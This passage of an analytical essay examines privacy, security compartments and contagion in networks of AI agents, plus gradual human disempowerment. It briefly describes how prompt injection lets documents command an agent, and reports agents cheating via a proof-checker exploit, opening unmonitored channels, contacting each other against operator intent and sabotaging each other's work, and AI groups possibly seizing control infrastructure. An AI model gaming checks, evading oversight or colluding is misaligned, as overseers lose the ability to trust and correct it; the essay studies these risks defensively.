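Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for the same effect in their scenarios and found no case in 179,098 checks where undisclosed information could be pieced together. Patil and colleagues had divided their facts so that the pieces would fit together, which the contents of ordinary messages may rarely do. The danger is probably greatest when somebody is looking for a secret.

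### Adding up numbers without sharing them

Some joint work doesn't require anyone to disclose their data. Suppose three hospitals have treated 12, 30 and 8 cases of a rare disease. They want to know the total, but none wants to reveal its own figure. A method called secure aggregation lets a server compute the total without having access to any hospital's own figure.

Each pair of hospitals first agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, between 0 and 999. For example, A and B might choose 417, A and C 845, and B and C 623. In each pair, one hospital adds the mask to its figure and the other subtracts it. The sums wrap around at 1,000, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so a masked figure reveals nothing about the real one.

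| Hospital | Calculation | Figure sent to the server |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 + 417 + 845 = 1,274 | 274 |
| B | 30 − 417 + 623 = 236 | 236 |
| C | 8 − 845 − 623 = −1,460 | 540 |

The server adds 274, 236 and 540 to get 1,050, which wraps around to 50. In general, as *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022) sets out, participant i sends

yᵢ = xᵢ + (masks shared with later participants) − (masks shared with earlier participants)

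where xᵢ is the true figure. Every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the total of the true figures remains.

If hospital C loses its connection before it sends anything, the masks it shared with A and B won't cancel. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) solves this by having participants give each other pieces of their secrets in advance, so that enough of those who remain can rebuild the missing masks. But a thousand participants form 499,500 pairs, and *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies the rebuilding as a major bottleneck in large groups. The method also can't stop A and B from sharing their counts with each other. Together they had 42 of the 50 cases, so they can work out that C had 8.

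### Noise and its price

A correct total can itself give someone away. If the hospitals report 50 cases on Monday and 51 on Tuesday, and a man knows that his neighbour was the only new patient, he has learned her diagnosis. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn this way by adding random noise to the result. A procedure is differentially private if, for any set of possible results,

P(result with her record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her record)

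and the same holds with the two sides swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, her record can make any result at most about 11 per cent more likely, so the man learns very little from it.

For a count like this one, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. With an ε of 0.1, the published figure would be off by 10 cases on average. That error is large for a total of 50 but negligible for one of 50,000, so differential privacy works best for large groups. The protection also weakens with each new release. After 30 daily reports, the combined ε is 3, which allows results to be up to 20 times as likely with her record as without it.

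Developers can also train language models this way, by adding noise during training, but this makes the models less accurate. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested a small Llama model on judging whether one sentence follows from another. With an ε of 3, its accuracy fell from 79.5 to 46.2 per cent, where guessing would score about a third. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its developers detected no memorised training text, but say it is less capable than models trained without differential privacy. In one comparison in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), an average of 43.2 per cent of VaultGemma's factual statements were correct, compared with 51.9 per cent for a Gemma 3 model of similar size. The two models also differ in other ways,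 so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

### The sale of Character.AI

None of these methods helps when a company already holds the data and sells it. Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI companions, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction nearly everything it owned. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reported that this included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had told chatbots posing as therapists about self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

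In November, 42 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to block the sale. The company's privacy policy had promised not to sell personal information for money, but *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that it also allowed disclosure if the company sold its assets. If privacy is control, users who accepted the policy had arguably agreed to the sale. Contextual integrity better explains why the sale alarmed people, because it would have changed both who received the information and on what terms. The opening bidder was a day-old company with undisclosed owners, and the attorneys general warned that the proposed agreement didn't bind it to the old privacy promises or to users' requests for deletion.

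A companion that forgot every past conversation would be worth little to its users, and many of them might rather see it change owners than lose it. This is a reason to transfer the chats of users who ask for it, but not everyone's.

The attorneys general wanted the court to at least keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. Character.AI's December 2026 announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, reported a winning bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said user data would go to the buyer, but not the accounts and data of under-18s. If it keeps to this, it will meet the request about children, except for those who gave a false age. Adults' data will still go to the buyer, even if they confided the same kinds of things.

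Nissenbaum noticed this kind of loophole in 2019. A company that takes over another can obtain data that the two could not lawfully have exchanged. She was therefore increasingly inclined to add a sixth parameter, how the recipient uses the information. That parameter would also matter if the patient's hospital and insurer merged.

### The case for mutual openness

The science fiction writer David Brin thinks limits on information flow protect the wrong people. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he imagines two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can watch the pictures, while in the other, anyone can, and the police station has cameras too. Brin expected the cameras to come whatever the law said, and argued that privacy laws would mostly stop ordinary people from watching while governments and rich companies continued. He thinks that if everyone can see, people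 who abuse what they know are likely to get caught. He compares this to a restaurant, where diners could stare at each other but rarely do, because others would notice.

His argument is strong when applied to institutions. Character.AI's bidders stood to learn a great deal about its users, who couldn't find out who owned the first bidder. Nissenbaum similarly argues that video cameras in public places remove the reciprocity of an ordinary street, because the people on film can't see who is watching.

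The case for mutual openness is weaker where one side has more power or more to lose. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that a patient whose doctor tells her to undress gains nothing by asking the doctor to undress first. An insurer that learns of a woman's depression can raise her premium, but she can do little with the insurer's accounts, even if an AI agent reads them for her. Openness also can't make an exposed secret private again, so it can protect secrets only by deterring people who fear being caught.

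Brin's idea could still help with messages between agents. If the patient could read everything her agent had told the insurer's agent, she could complain that it had shared the psychiatrist's notes, which would never appear in the final answer. The log would have to be closed to almost everyone else, because it would contain every private detail the agents had exchanged.

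## Security: who can affect whom

A security boundary determines what each party can technically do, whether or not it has the right to do it. This differs from property and privacy rules, which determine who may act and who may know. A rule that only the patient may read her agent's log won't keep the insurer's agent out if the file has no access controls. Because a security boundary works regardless of rights, it can therefore protect wrongdoers too, and encryption hides a swindler's accounts just as it hides a patient's notes.

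### Least authority

Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975. Under this principle, each part of a system should have only the permissions its job requires. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares this to the permissions on a phone. A torch app doesn't need the owner's contacts, so the phone can block the app from reading them.

Employers rarely apply the principle task by task, because nobody has time to reset a clerk's permissions before every job. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is practical for AI agents, because their tasks arrive as text and a program can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. An agent can't misuse a password that isn't in the system, however capable it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*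 (2026) also recommends matching an agent's permissions to its current task and granting more only with explicit approval.

A list of permissions doesn't show everything an agent can bring about. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent that can't open a file may still be able to approve another agent's request to open it. Least authority is a stricter principle that also limits what an agent can do through others. If a hospital's booking agent can't read the psychiatrist's notes but can tell the records agent to summarise any file, its authority extends beyond its own permissions.

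Those two agents share a trust domain, part of a network whose members act on each other's requests without further checks. A compartment is part of a network that exchanges data and commands with the rest only through controlled openings. Two departments with separate networks are not separate compartments if one administrator's password opens both.

Google illustrates small compartments with a system that handles warranty claims. One agent asks a second whether a product is under warranty. The second takes the serial number, looks up the terms and returns only a short status such as "Covered", so the first can do its job without seeing the warranty records. The second agent also looks up the customer's name and address for a third, which arranges the delivery.

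### Information that works as a command

Ordinary programs usually keep commands separate from data. If a patient types "cancel all appointments" into the comments box of a booking form, the program should store the words. But a language model receives as text both its user's instructions and the documents it reads, and it can mistake one for the other.

Suppose a woman asks her agent to summarise her email. In one message, her sister writes to their brother, "please cancel the restaurant". The agent should report this request and leave the booking alone, but the woman could have used the same words to instruct the agent.

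The programmer Simon Willison quotes Google's principle that systems must reliably distinguish an authorised user's instructions from any other input. Training can make mistakes rarer but can't rule them out, so Google combines defences that depend on a model's reasoning with fixed controls. For example, a fixed control could block every cancellation until the woman confirms it.

Anyone who can send information to a language model also has a small chance of commanding it. A hospital that lets its agents read messages from a thousand outside agents gives each outside agent some chance of influencing what the hospital's agents do.

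### When a fault starts to spread

If 1,000 agents never communicate and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of developing a fault on a given day, there will be one fault a day on average. Twice as many agents will have twice as many faults. If the agents are connected, one agent's fault can also cause faults in others, and the number of faults no longer grows in proportion to the number of agents.

Suppose a faulty agent passes its error on in messages until somebody repairs it. The average number of agents it infects is

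spread number = contacts per hour × chance of transmission × hours until repair

With 20 contacts an hour, a 2 per cent chance of transmission and two hours until repair, the spread number is 20 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.8. Each round of infections is smaller than the last, so the error dies out. With 40 contacts an hour, the spread number is 1.6 and the error spreads.

If the spread number R is below 1, one fault infects an average of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) agents in total, including the first.

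| Contacts per hour | Spread number | Average total from one fault | Tenth round, starting from 100 faulty agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.7 | almost none |
| 20 | 0.8 | 5 | 11 |
| 40 | 1.6 | no limit except the size of the network | about 11,000 |

Doubling the number of contacts from 10 to 20 triples the damage, but doubling it again to 40 turns a minor local problem into a threat to the whole network. An operator who had seen only the first increase could easily be unprepared for the second.

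*Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread between agents, gives a rough version of the same threshold. If an agent passes an idea to each agent it meets with probability p, the idea tends to spread when agents meet more than 1/p others. If p is 2 per cent, the threshold is 50 others. In the example, a faulty agent meets 40 others before repair at the lower rate and 80 at the higher one, so the fault tends to spread only at the higher rate.

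The calculation assumes that every contact is with a different agent, but twenty messages to the same agent can infect only that one. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that repeated contacts, limited capacity and shared causes of failure can all change the threshold, so operators have to estimate the spread number for each system. It also distinguishes whether a message arrives from whether the recipient adopts the harmful behaviour, because an error spreads only if both happen.

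In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) gave a false claim to one of six instances of Grok 4.3 and varied how many others each instance could message. On average, a third of the first instance's neighbours adopted the claim in every version, so it convinced 0.67 others when it had two neighbours, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five. But a group of six soon has no new members left to tell, and in the longer runs no more than a third of the other instances adopted the claim on average.

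### How compartments limit an infection

Compartments lower the first factor, contacts per hour. If a gateway blocks half of an agent's 40 contacts, the spread number falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Repairing agents in one hour instead of two would have the same effect.

The gateway won't lower the spread number if agents replace the lost contacts with new ones inside their own compartment. In a related result, Niu and colleagues prove that if each sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its recipients, adding recipients doesn't make it easier for an error to start spreading. An operator therefore has to limit total contact rather than the number of links.

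Compartments can limit the damage even when errors spread freely inside them. If a network of 10,000 agents is divided into compartments of 100, a fault that can't leave its compartment can infect at most 100 agents. But the compartments have to be fairly well sealed. Suppose all 100 agents are infected and each still makes one outside contact an hour. With the same 2% chance of transmission per contact and two-hour repair time, they will infect an average of 100 × 1 × 0.02 × 2 = 4 agents elsewhere, each of which can start an outbreak in its own compartment. Keeping that number below 1 would require agents to average less than one outside contact every four hours, or the gateway to remove more than three quarters of the harmful messages.

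### Populations that run one model

Suppose a fault affects only one model, and half the agents in the network run a different one. Half of a faulty agent's 40 contacts then cannot spread the fault, which again lowers the spread number from 1.6 to 0.8. More generally, an infection dies out if the resistant share of the population is above 1 − 1/R, or 37.5 per cent for a spread number R of 1.6. Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how many people need a vaccine. If every agent in a swarm runs the same model, the resistant share may be zero.

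When a honeybee queen mates with many males, her workers differ more genetically. This gives them more reason to cheat each other, but it also tends to make the hive suffer less from some diseases.

Instances of one model can still behave differently. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which all 100 agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro. One found a flaw in the program that checked their mathematical proofs. Constantin reports that the exploit spread in 27 minutes, but only 14 per cent of the agents cheated and a quarter reported the cheating. The group had some resistance to bad behaviour, but it might have had none to a fault in software that every agent ran, because an agent's willingness to follow rules wouldn't protect it from a crash.

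Animals also combine barriers with other defences. Skin keeps most microbes out, and immune cells attack those that get in. Immune genes vary so much between people that a microbe that overcomes one person's defences may fail against another's. But an overactive immune system can attack the body's own tissue, much as an overly strict filter blocks legitimate messages.

AI systems have an advantage over animals because a company can quickly repair every instance of a model with one update. But the same channel can spread a mistake just as widely. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

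In 1983 the US military moved many of its users from ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, to a separate network called MILNET, with controlled links between the two. It closed those links in November 1988, while the Morris worm, a self-copying program, was spreading. The worm could run on only two kinds of computer, and by the usual estimate it reached about 6,000 machines, a tenth of those online. Some sites disconnected to protect themselves, but this also delayed the instructions for removing the worm.

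### Segments and identifiers

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis, would divide markets for AI agents into nested segments with firewalls between them. An agent that runs code couldn't directly call an agent with access to data, and would have to send its request through a slow, monitored gateway. Each agent would register a role, such as data analyst, and the market would allow only the actions that fit that role. If an agent began creating new agents unusually fast, the system could quarantine it.

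Each agent, and any agent it helped to create, would also have a permanent cryptographic identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. At present, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent can create others without registration or any record of the legal authority under which they act.

The proposal describes the identifiers as "unforgeable", but according to a Russian news report, *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта*, the researchers acknowledge that identifiers can be copied and forged, and that monitoring every interaction may cost too much. The difference may come partly from what "forge" means. Faking a digital signature without its secret key is extremely hard, but anyone who copies the key can sign as its owner.

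Copies of agents cause a similar problem. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) argues that there is no sure way to distinguish one agent among thousands with the same structure. If several instances share a key, a signature may identify their owner but not the instance that acted. Knowing the owner may be enough for someone seeking compensation, but an engineer trying to stop one faulty instance has to know which one it is.

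Identifiers also affect privacy. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which describes an identity system for agents in China, argues that people have good reasons not to show their legal identity to every platform their agents use. A shop could see only the identifier, and in a dispute a court could order whoever holds the register to name the owner.

Tomašev and colleagues have other doubts about their plan. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so customers may choose less careful ones. They suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate beforehand. They also worry that powerful people, or a group of AI agents, could take over the central infrastructure and use its register and gateways to shut out rivals or turn off the safeguards.

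### What separation costs

A completely sealed agent market would be useless, and separating agents from each other can also make their answers less accurate. Niu and colleagues show that agents may need many links to reach accurate answers but few links to stop errors. In their example, each of 32 agents would get a question right 65 per cent of the time alone. To reach 90 per cent, each agent has to take a majority vote among its own answer and those of 16 neighbours.

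They assume that, before correction, an agent with an error exposes each neighbour to it 0.12 times on average. The limit on safe connections then depends on how readily agents accept errors:

| Chance of accepting an error | Spread number with 16 neighbours | Most neighbours before errors spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 0.32 | all 31 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.64 | 24 |
| 2 in 3 | 1.28 | 12 |

In the last case, no network is both accurate and safe, because accuracy requires at least 16 neighbours but safety allows at most 12. Making the agents more sceptical would help more than rearranging their links. The example assumes that agents make independent mistakes, but instances of one model often make the same mistakes, so they may need more neighbours to reach 90 per cent accuracy, or may never reach it.

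How much separation hinders cooperation also depends on the task. In the simulated settlement in Pal, Wang and Buehler's *SwarmWorld*, working together increased the range of machines more than it improved the best one. The agents formed fairly distinct neighbourhoods with limited connections between them, which suggests that agents can cooperate productively while partly separated.

Least authority also has everyday drawbacks. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains that companies often have to choose between giving agents too many permissions and interrupting their work. If an agent asks its user to approve forty small steps, she will probably stop reading the requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system prevents.

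Closing channels can also backfire. According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, the DeepMind researchers who studied the 100 agents warned that agents without legitimate channels will set up unmonitored ones. The experiment doesn't show whether its agents would have done this, because they had a message board from the start. The July 2026 incident is better evidence, because those agents made contact even though OpenAI meant them to work separately. But they could make contact only because the separation had gaps, so the incident is also a reason to separate agents more securely. In the DeepMind experiment, the cheating and the warnings about it spread through the same channels, so closing them would have hindered both.

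## Whether the boundaries last as networks become more integrated

Separation makes agents slower and sometimes less accurate, so competition might gradually remove the boundaries between them. Sotala (2009), in *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, made this argument about uploads, another name for brain emulations. Like Shulman's argument about copies that accept deletion, it relies on competition to spread whatever works best:

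1. Groups that share information faster outcompete the rest.
2. Minds share information fastest when nothing separates them.
3. Competition will therefore remove the boundaries between minds.

Sotala supports the first premise with the example of an airliner's cockpit. While flight control is still giving the captain a new altitude, the other pilots hear it too and begin to adjust the controls. If the captain misses a word, the co-pilot can supply it. The crew benefits from sharing information, but the example also counts against the second premise, because the co-pilot can correct the captain only if each of them heard the message separately.

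Competition rewards groups that share information quickly among themselves and keep it secret from outsiders, so it may weaken the boundaries inside a group and strengthen the one around it. For example, a drug company whose chemists share results within the hour may beat its rivals to a new medicine, but not if the rivals can read the results too.

A group can share information faster and still solve problems worse, so even if open minds share fastest, as the second premise holds, they may not solve problems best. People's judgements lose much of their combined value when they copy each other, and ten separate teams of AI agents outperformed one team of a hundred agents.

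Simulations suggest when networks develop divisions. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012), networks evolved modules, clusters with many links inside and few between them, when selection penalized each link. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), networks without this penalty did not become hierarchical even when their task was. AI makes many links easier to maintain, so boundaries that exist only to save on communication may well disappear. But the penalized networks also performed better and adapted faster, so easier links don't guarantee a better network. Each link between AI agents can also spread faults.

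Sotala recognised that minds would need to trust each other before they joined, because closely linked systems can do each other a lot of damage. He expected this to be easy for copies, since each could trust the others as much as itself. But Anthropic's three instances sabotaged each other's work, which is evidence against his expectation.

### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose influence without anyone crossing a boundary. In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment. They argued that states, economies and cultures have served people partly because they needed human labour and thought. For example, a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If it can raise the same money from a few automated companies, that reason gets weaker.

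Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes how the process would spread in their account. People lose their jobs and their role in economic decisions, AI-generated content changes the culture, and AI runs an effective bureaucracy in which citizens have no say. A woman in such a society might still own her house, keep her medical records private and have a computer that nobody can break into. Her boundaries would be intact, but she would have very little influence on anything outside them.

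Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models when trade alone can protect people from this. Suppose people share a stock of resources with an AI that cares nothing for them. The AI has made resources so productive that people would be as well off as before with a quarter of them. If the AI could produce only 60 per cent of its full output without human help, it gains by giving people a quarter and keeping 75 per cent. If it could produce 80 per cent alone, it does better by giving them nothing. In general, a deal can make both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

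θ < 1 − x

where θ is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce alone. The share people must receive, x, has to be large enough both to restore their old standard of living and to keep their labour and institutions working.

Once θ passes this limit, people can keep their position only if they can do the AI serious harm or if it cares about them. Mohseni assumes that θ rises as AI improves and doesn't derive this from the model. New kinds of work for people might keep appearing, and AI would then still need people.

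*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people will still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, so a few people are more likely to gain most of the power than everyone is to lose it. The post guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times as likely as a future in which researchers solve the technical problem of alignment but everyone still loses power. This is a good reply to the claim that everybody would lose influence, but it doesn't show that people who own no shares would keep theirs. Owners also need courts and police to enforce their rights, and those institutions might stop needing most people.

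Jedlička has a different objection, that such accounts include only the feedback that reinforces the trend. They leave out strikes, protests, new laws and open conflict, any of which could slow or reverse the process. Many historical examples support this. But a strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers the next day, so resistance has to come while institutions still need the people who resist.

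### Two watchmakers

An older line of thought suggests that complex systems need internal divisions. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers phone them often, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

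If the chance of an interruption at each step is p, the chance of finishing n steps in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a p of 1 per cent, Hora finishes a ten-step unit about 90 per cent of the time, while Tempus finishes a watch about once in 23,000 attempts. The average number of steps needed to complete n in a row is

[1/(1 − p)ⁿ − 1] / p

This gives about 10.6 steps for each of Hora's units. He has to complete 111 of them, so a watch takes him about 1,170 steps. Tempus needs about 2.3 million, or roughly 2,000 times as many. (Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000.)

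The story is better at explaining how complex things get built than why they would stay divided. A finished watch would keep time just as well if somebody welded its units together. But a network of people and AI is never finished, because companies keep updating its parts and some parts are always failing. Computers can also save their state after every step, which Tempus could not do, so very little work is lost in an interruption even if the system has no separate units. Saving helps less when the saved version already contains the fault, because engineers still have to find the faulty part, which is easier if the parts are fairly independent.

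Simon thought the parts could have some effect on each other. He describes a building in which thick walls divide the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will reach almost the same temperature within hours, but the rooms will take days to even out. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run each room's temperature changes almost independently of the others, and in the long run the other rooms affect it only through their overall temperature, not through the temperatures of individual cubicles.

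On this view, a boundary can last even if a lot crosses it. Two companies might exchange a hundred times as many messages as they did ten years ago and remain just as distinct, if messages inside each company have multiplied too.

### Parts that grow apart

Distance may create boundaries even in a system that starts out unified. In *An argument for expecting distributed, multi-agent AI systems*, a 2021 sketch, the philosopher Nora Ammann begins from the fact that an AI system has to keep learning because the world keeps changing. Much of what it needs to learn is local, and information takes time to travel. A signal needs about 85 milliseconds to get from London to Sydney through optical fibre, long enough for an ordinary processor to run about 250 million cycles. Different parts of a worldwide system therefore have different information at any moment.

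Ammann imagines that the system sends part of itself to a distant corner of the universe. While that part is away, the main system changes its views in important ways. When the part returns, each side has reason to suspect that the other has been plotting against it, so neither shares information that could endanger its security, though they may still exchange weather forecasts. Ammann concludes that individuality comes in degrees, and that two parts can be one system for some purposes and two for others.

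The argument is weakest where it infers different aims from different information. Crews in two lifeboats from the same ship see different stretches of water, but both want to find survivors. AI systems could also inspect each other's records when they met, which people can't do. On the other hand, conflicting instructions alone turned Anthropic's instances against each other, without any great distance between them. Ammann says the argument is not sufficient on its own, but it does make permanent, complete unity look hard to maintain, especially if the parts have different jobs.

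### Membranes and mitochondria

Bodies are among the most integrated systems we know, and nearly all their cells keep their membranes. Heart muscle cells beat together because electrical signals pass between them through tiny channels, which leave each cell's membrane otherwise intact. Some cells do merge, as when many fuse to form a single fibre in a leg muscle. But the usual arrangement in biology is a boundary with controlled openings.

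Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy, went much further towards a merger. They descend from bacteria that began to live inside another cell more than 1.8 billion years ago. According to *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* (Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues, 2024), over 99 per cent of the bacteria's original genes have since disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus. *Mitonuclear Interactions in the Maintenance of Mitochondrial Integrity* reports that human mitochondria carry genes for 13 proteins and import about a thousand others.

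Kelly (2021), in *The economics of organellar gene loss and endosymbiotic gene transfer*, explains much of this by the energy needed to make DNA. A human cell has about 5,000 copies of the mitochondrial genome but only two of the nuclear one. If a gene of 1,000 base pairs (the units of DNA) moves to the nucleus, the cell has about five million fewer base pairs to make. It then has to import the protein into the mitochondrion, which also takes energy. The move still saves energy for most genes, but not for those whose proteins the mitochondrion needs in very large amounts.

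Butenko and colleagues find no lineage of oxygen-using complex cells whose mitochondria have lost all their genes, though some models predict that they eventually should. They also find relatively few changes in the last billion years. Some genes are hard to move because their proteins can't easily get through the membranes, or because the mitochondrion needs to control them on the spot. So although the loss of 99 per cent of the genes looks like good evidence for erosion, the process may stop before it removes the rest.

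The mitochondrion kept its membranes while losing most of its independence, so a boundary can outlast the autonomy it once protected. A company that moves all its records, planning and customer service to one AI provider may likewise keep its own name, bank account and passwords but be unable to work for a day without the provider.

### Somewhere to walk away to

Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, proposed in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) that boundaries have a role in bargaining that game theory has neglected. He uses "boundary" to mean something like a membrane in a general sense, a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings. His examples include skin, a garden fence, a firewall and a national border.

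The result of a negotiation depends partly on the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. Critch argues that nobody can treat this point as fixed unless something protects it. A woman selling her car can turn down a bad offer because she can drive home and lock the door. If the buyer could follow her in and take the keys, she would probably accept much less.

Suppose a clinic and a software company could earn $100,000 by working together. Alone, the clinic would earn $50,000 and the company $10,000. They agree to divide equally whatever the deal adds to those amounts. Now suppose the company finds a way to lock the clinic out of its own records:

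| | Clinic's fallback | Company's fallback | Clinic gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The records are secure | $50,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| The company could lock them | $0 | $10,000 | $45,000 | $55,000 |

The company never has to carry out the threat. Both sides accept the second deal, but the clinic gets less than the $50,000 it would have earned if the two had never met. Mohseni worries that a peaceful agreement between people and AI could likewise leave the weaker side worse off than before.

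Critch suggests that agents might agree to respect each other's boundaries if they had to decide before knowing which side they would be on. This is a good reason to set such rules early, while nobody is sure who will be stronger, but it gives a company that already holds the clinic's records much less reason to comply. A commenter on the post objected that some boundaries are arbitrary and deserve to be violated. Price-fixing companies, for example, have no right to keep investigators away from their secret agreements.

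### Why the four boundaries may part ways

If the hospital and insurer from the knee operation merged, the property boundary between them would disappear, but their security compartments might stay in place for years, particularly if the law required them. A company can also lose its security compartments while keeping all its property, if it gives an outside agent the password to every system.

Privacy boundaries are probably the most fragile. Each new connection creates information flows that are immediately useful to somebody, while the harm may come years later, when it is too late to undo. Methods such as secure aggregation help only where people choose to use them.

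Security boundaries are the most likely to get stronger, because isolating parts of a network well becomes more valuable as the network becomes more integrated. But operators often learn this only after an accident, and a provider that runs everyone's agents may have access to all the isolated parts.

Property boundaries will move often, because mergers and sales are routine and AI may change which tasks are worth keeping inside a firm. Ownership also gives owners less control the more they depend on others. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others turn hostile. It gives the example of American military supply chains, most of which depend on production in China, so the United States relies on a rival to help make the weapons it owns.

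The same essay gives a reason to expect people to defend property anyway. Property rights set a clear boundary, so people can recognise a violation and unite against it. Groups that protect themselves from commercial pressure, such as churches and the Amish, can also try out ways of living that others later learn from. Efficiency brings quick, measurable gains, while the benefits of autonomy appear mainly in a crisis or over generations. This suggests owners will give up a lot of autonomy in ordinary years and try to regain it after a shock.

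Whether the subject boundary lasts depends on the kind of subject. Instances of one model can exchange their whole records, so the boundary between them may disappear within seconds and return when they get different instructions. Human minds are much harder to join. A person who has lost her privacy, property and influence can still be the only one who feels her toothache.

### Boundaries around larger units

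Boundaries might also move outward to surround larger groups. If competition rewards groups that share information freely among their members and keep it from outsiders, the boundaries between small units should weaken while a stronger one forms around the larger group. For example, three regional insurers that merge to compete with a national one might combine their customer records and let their AI agents command each other, then build better defences against everyone else.

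The AI industry shows signs of this. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Their thousands of customers are still separately owned companies, but a fault at one provider could affect many of them on the same day, so for this kind of failure the relevant boundary is around all of a provider's customers rather than around each company.

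The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have proposed a more radical version, in which people and AI become a single evolutionary individual. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, they compare this with the merger that produced complex cells. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* says the test is whether combinations of people and AI vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, so that selection can act on them.

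Today's AI assistants fall far short of this condition. A company can replace the model behind millions of assistants in one update, so a particular family has very little to inherit. A family might one day pass on an assistant that had learned the family's habits over three generations, and families with better assistants might have more surviving children.

Relocation also has limits. Larger units are harder to manage, and they can break up. Simon notes that when Alexander the Great died, his empire split into some of the major parts from which he had assembled it. Old boundaries can evidently survive inside a larger unit and matter again under stress. A unit that included the whole world would also have no rivals, so competition could not explain why it held together.

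### Measurements that would tell the outcomes apart

Total traffic can't show which outcome is happening, because it would rise in all three. Simon's building suggests something better, which is to compare traffic inside units with traffic between them, and to do so at several sizes. Suppose researchers count the messages that an average pair of agents exchanges each day, where some firms belong to the same alliance:

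| | Same firm | Different firms, same alliance | Different alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Boundaries last | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Boundaries disappear | 1,000 | 950 | 900 |
| Boundaries move outward | 1,000 | 950 | 1 |

If the boundaries last, agents in one firm still exchange ten times as many messages with each other as with the rest of their alliance. If the boundaries disappear, an agent's firm or alliance hardly affects which agents it exchanges messages with. If they move outward, the firms within each alliance blend together, but the alliances become more distinct.

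Counting messages reveals little about their effects, so each boundary also needs its own test. For the subject boundary, researchers could change one instance's record and see how many others then behave differently. For property, they could count how many independent owners would have to approve a change to the whole network. For privacy, they could give one agent a harmless invented fact and track who receives it. For security, they could introduce a harmless fault and measure how far it spreads. They would have to repeat these tests over several years, because a single result shows only where the boundaries are now.

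Outages are a natural experiment for testing these boundaries. If one company's systems go down and its neighbours continue normally, the boundary between them still works, but if every customer of the same provider stops at once, the working boundary is around the provider. Engineers could also cut selected links for an hour at a time and record which units keep working without them.

None of this would detect gradual disempowerment, which can happen while every boundary stays in place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. No measurement can prove "never", but a city that uses AI to decide who gets housing could test whether it still has a realistic way to restore its influence. Once a year, its council could overrule the system on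 a real policy, have its own staff run the service for a week, and see whether the change took effect.
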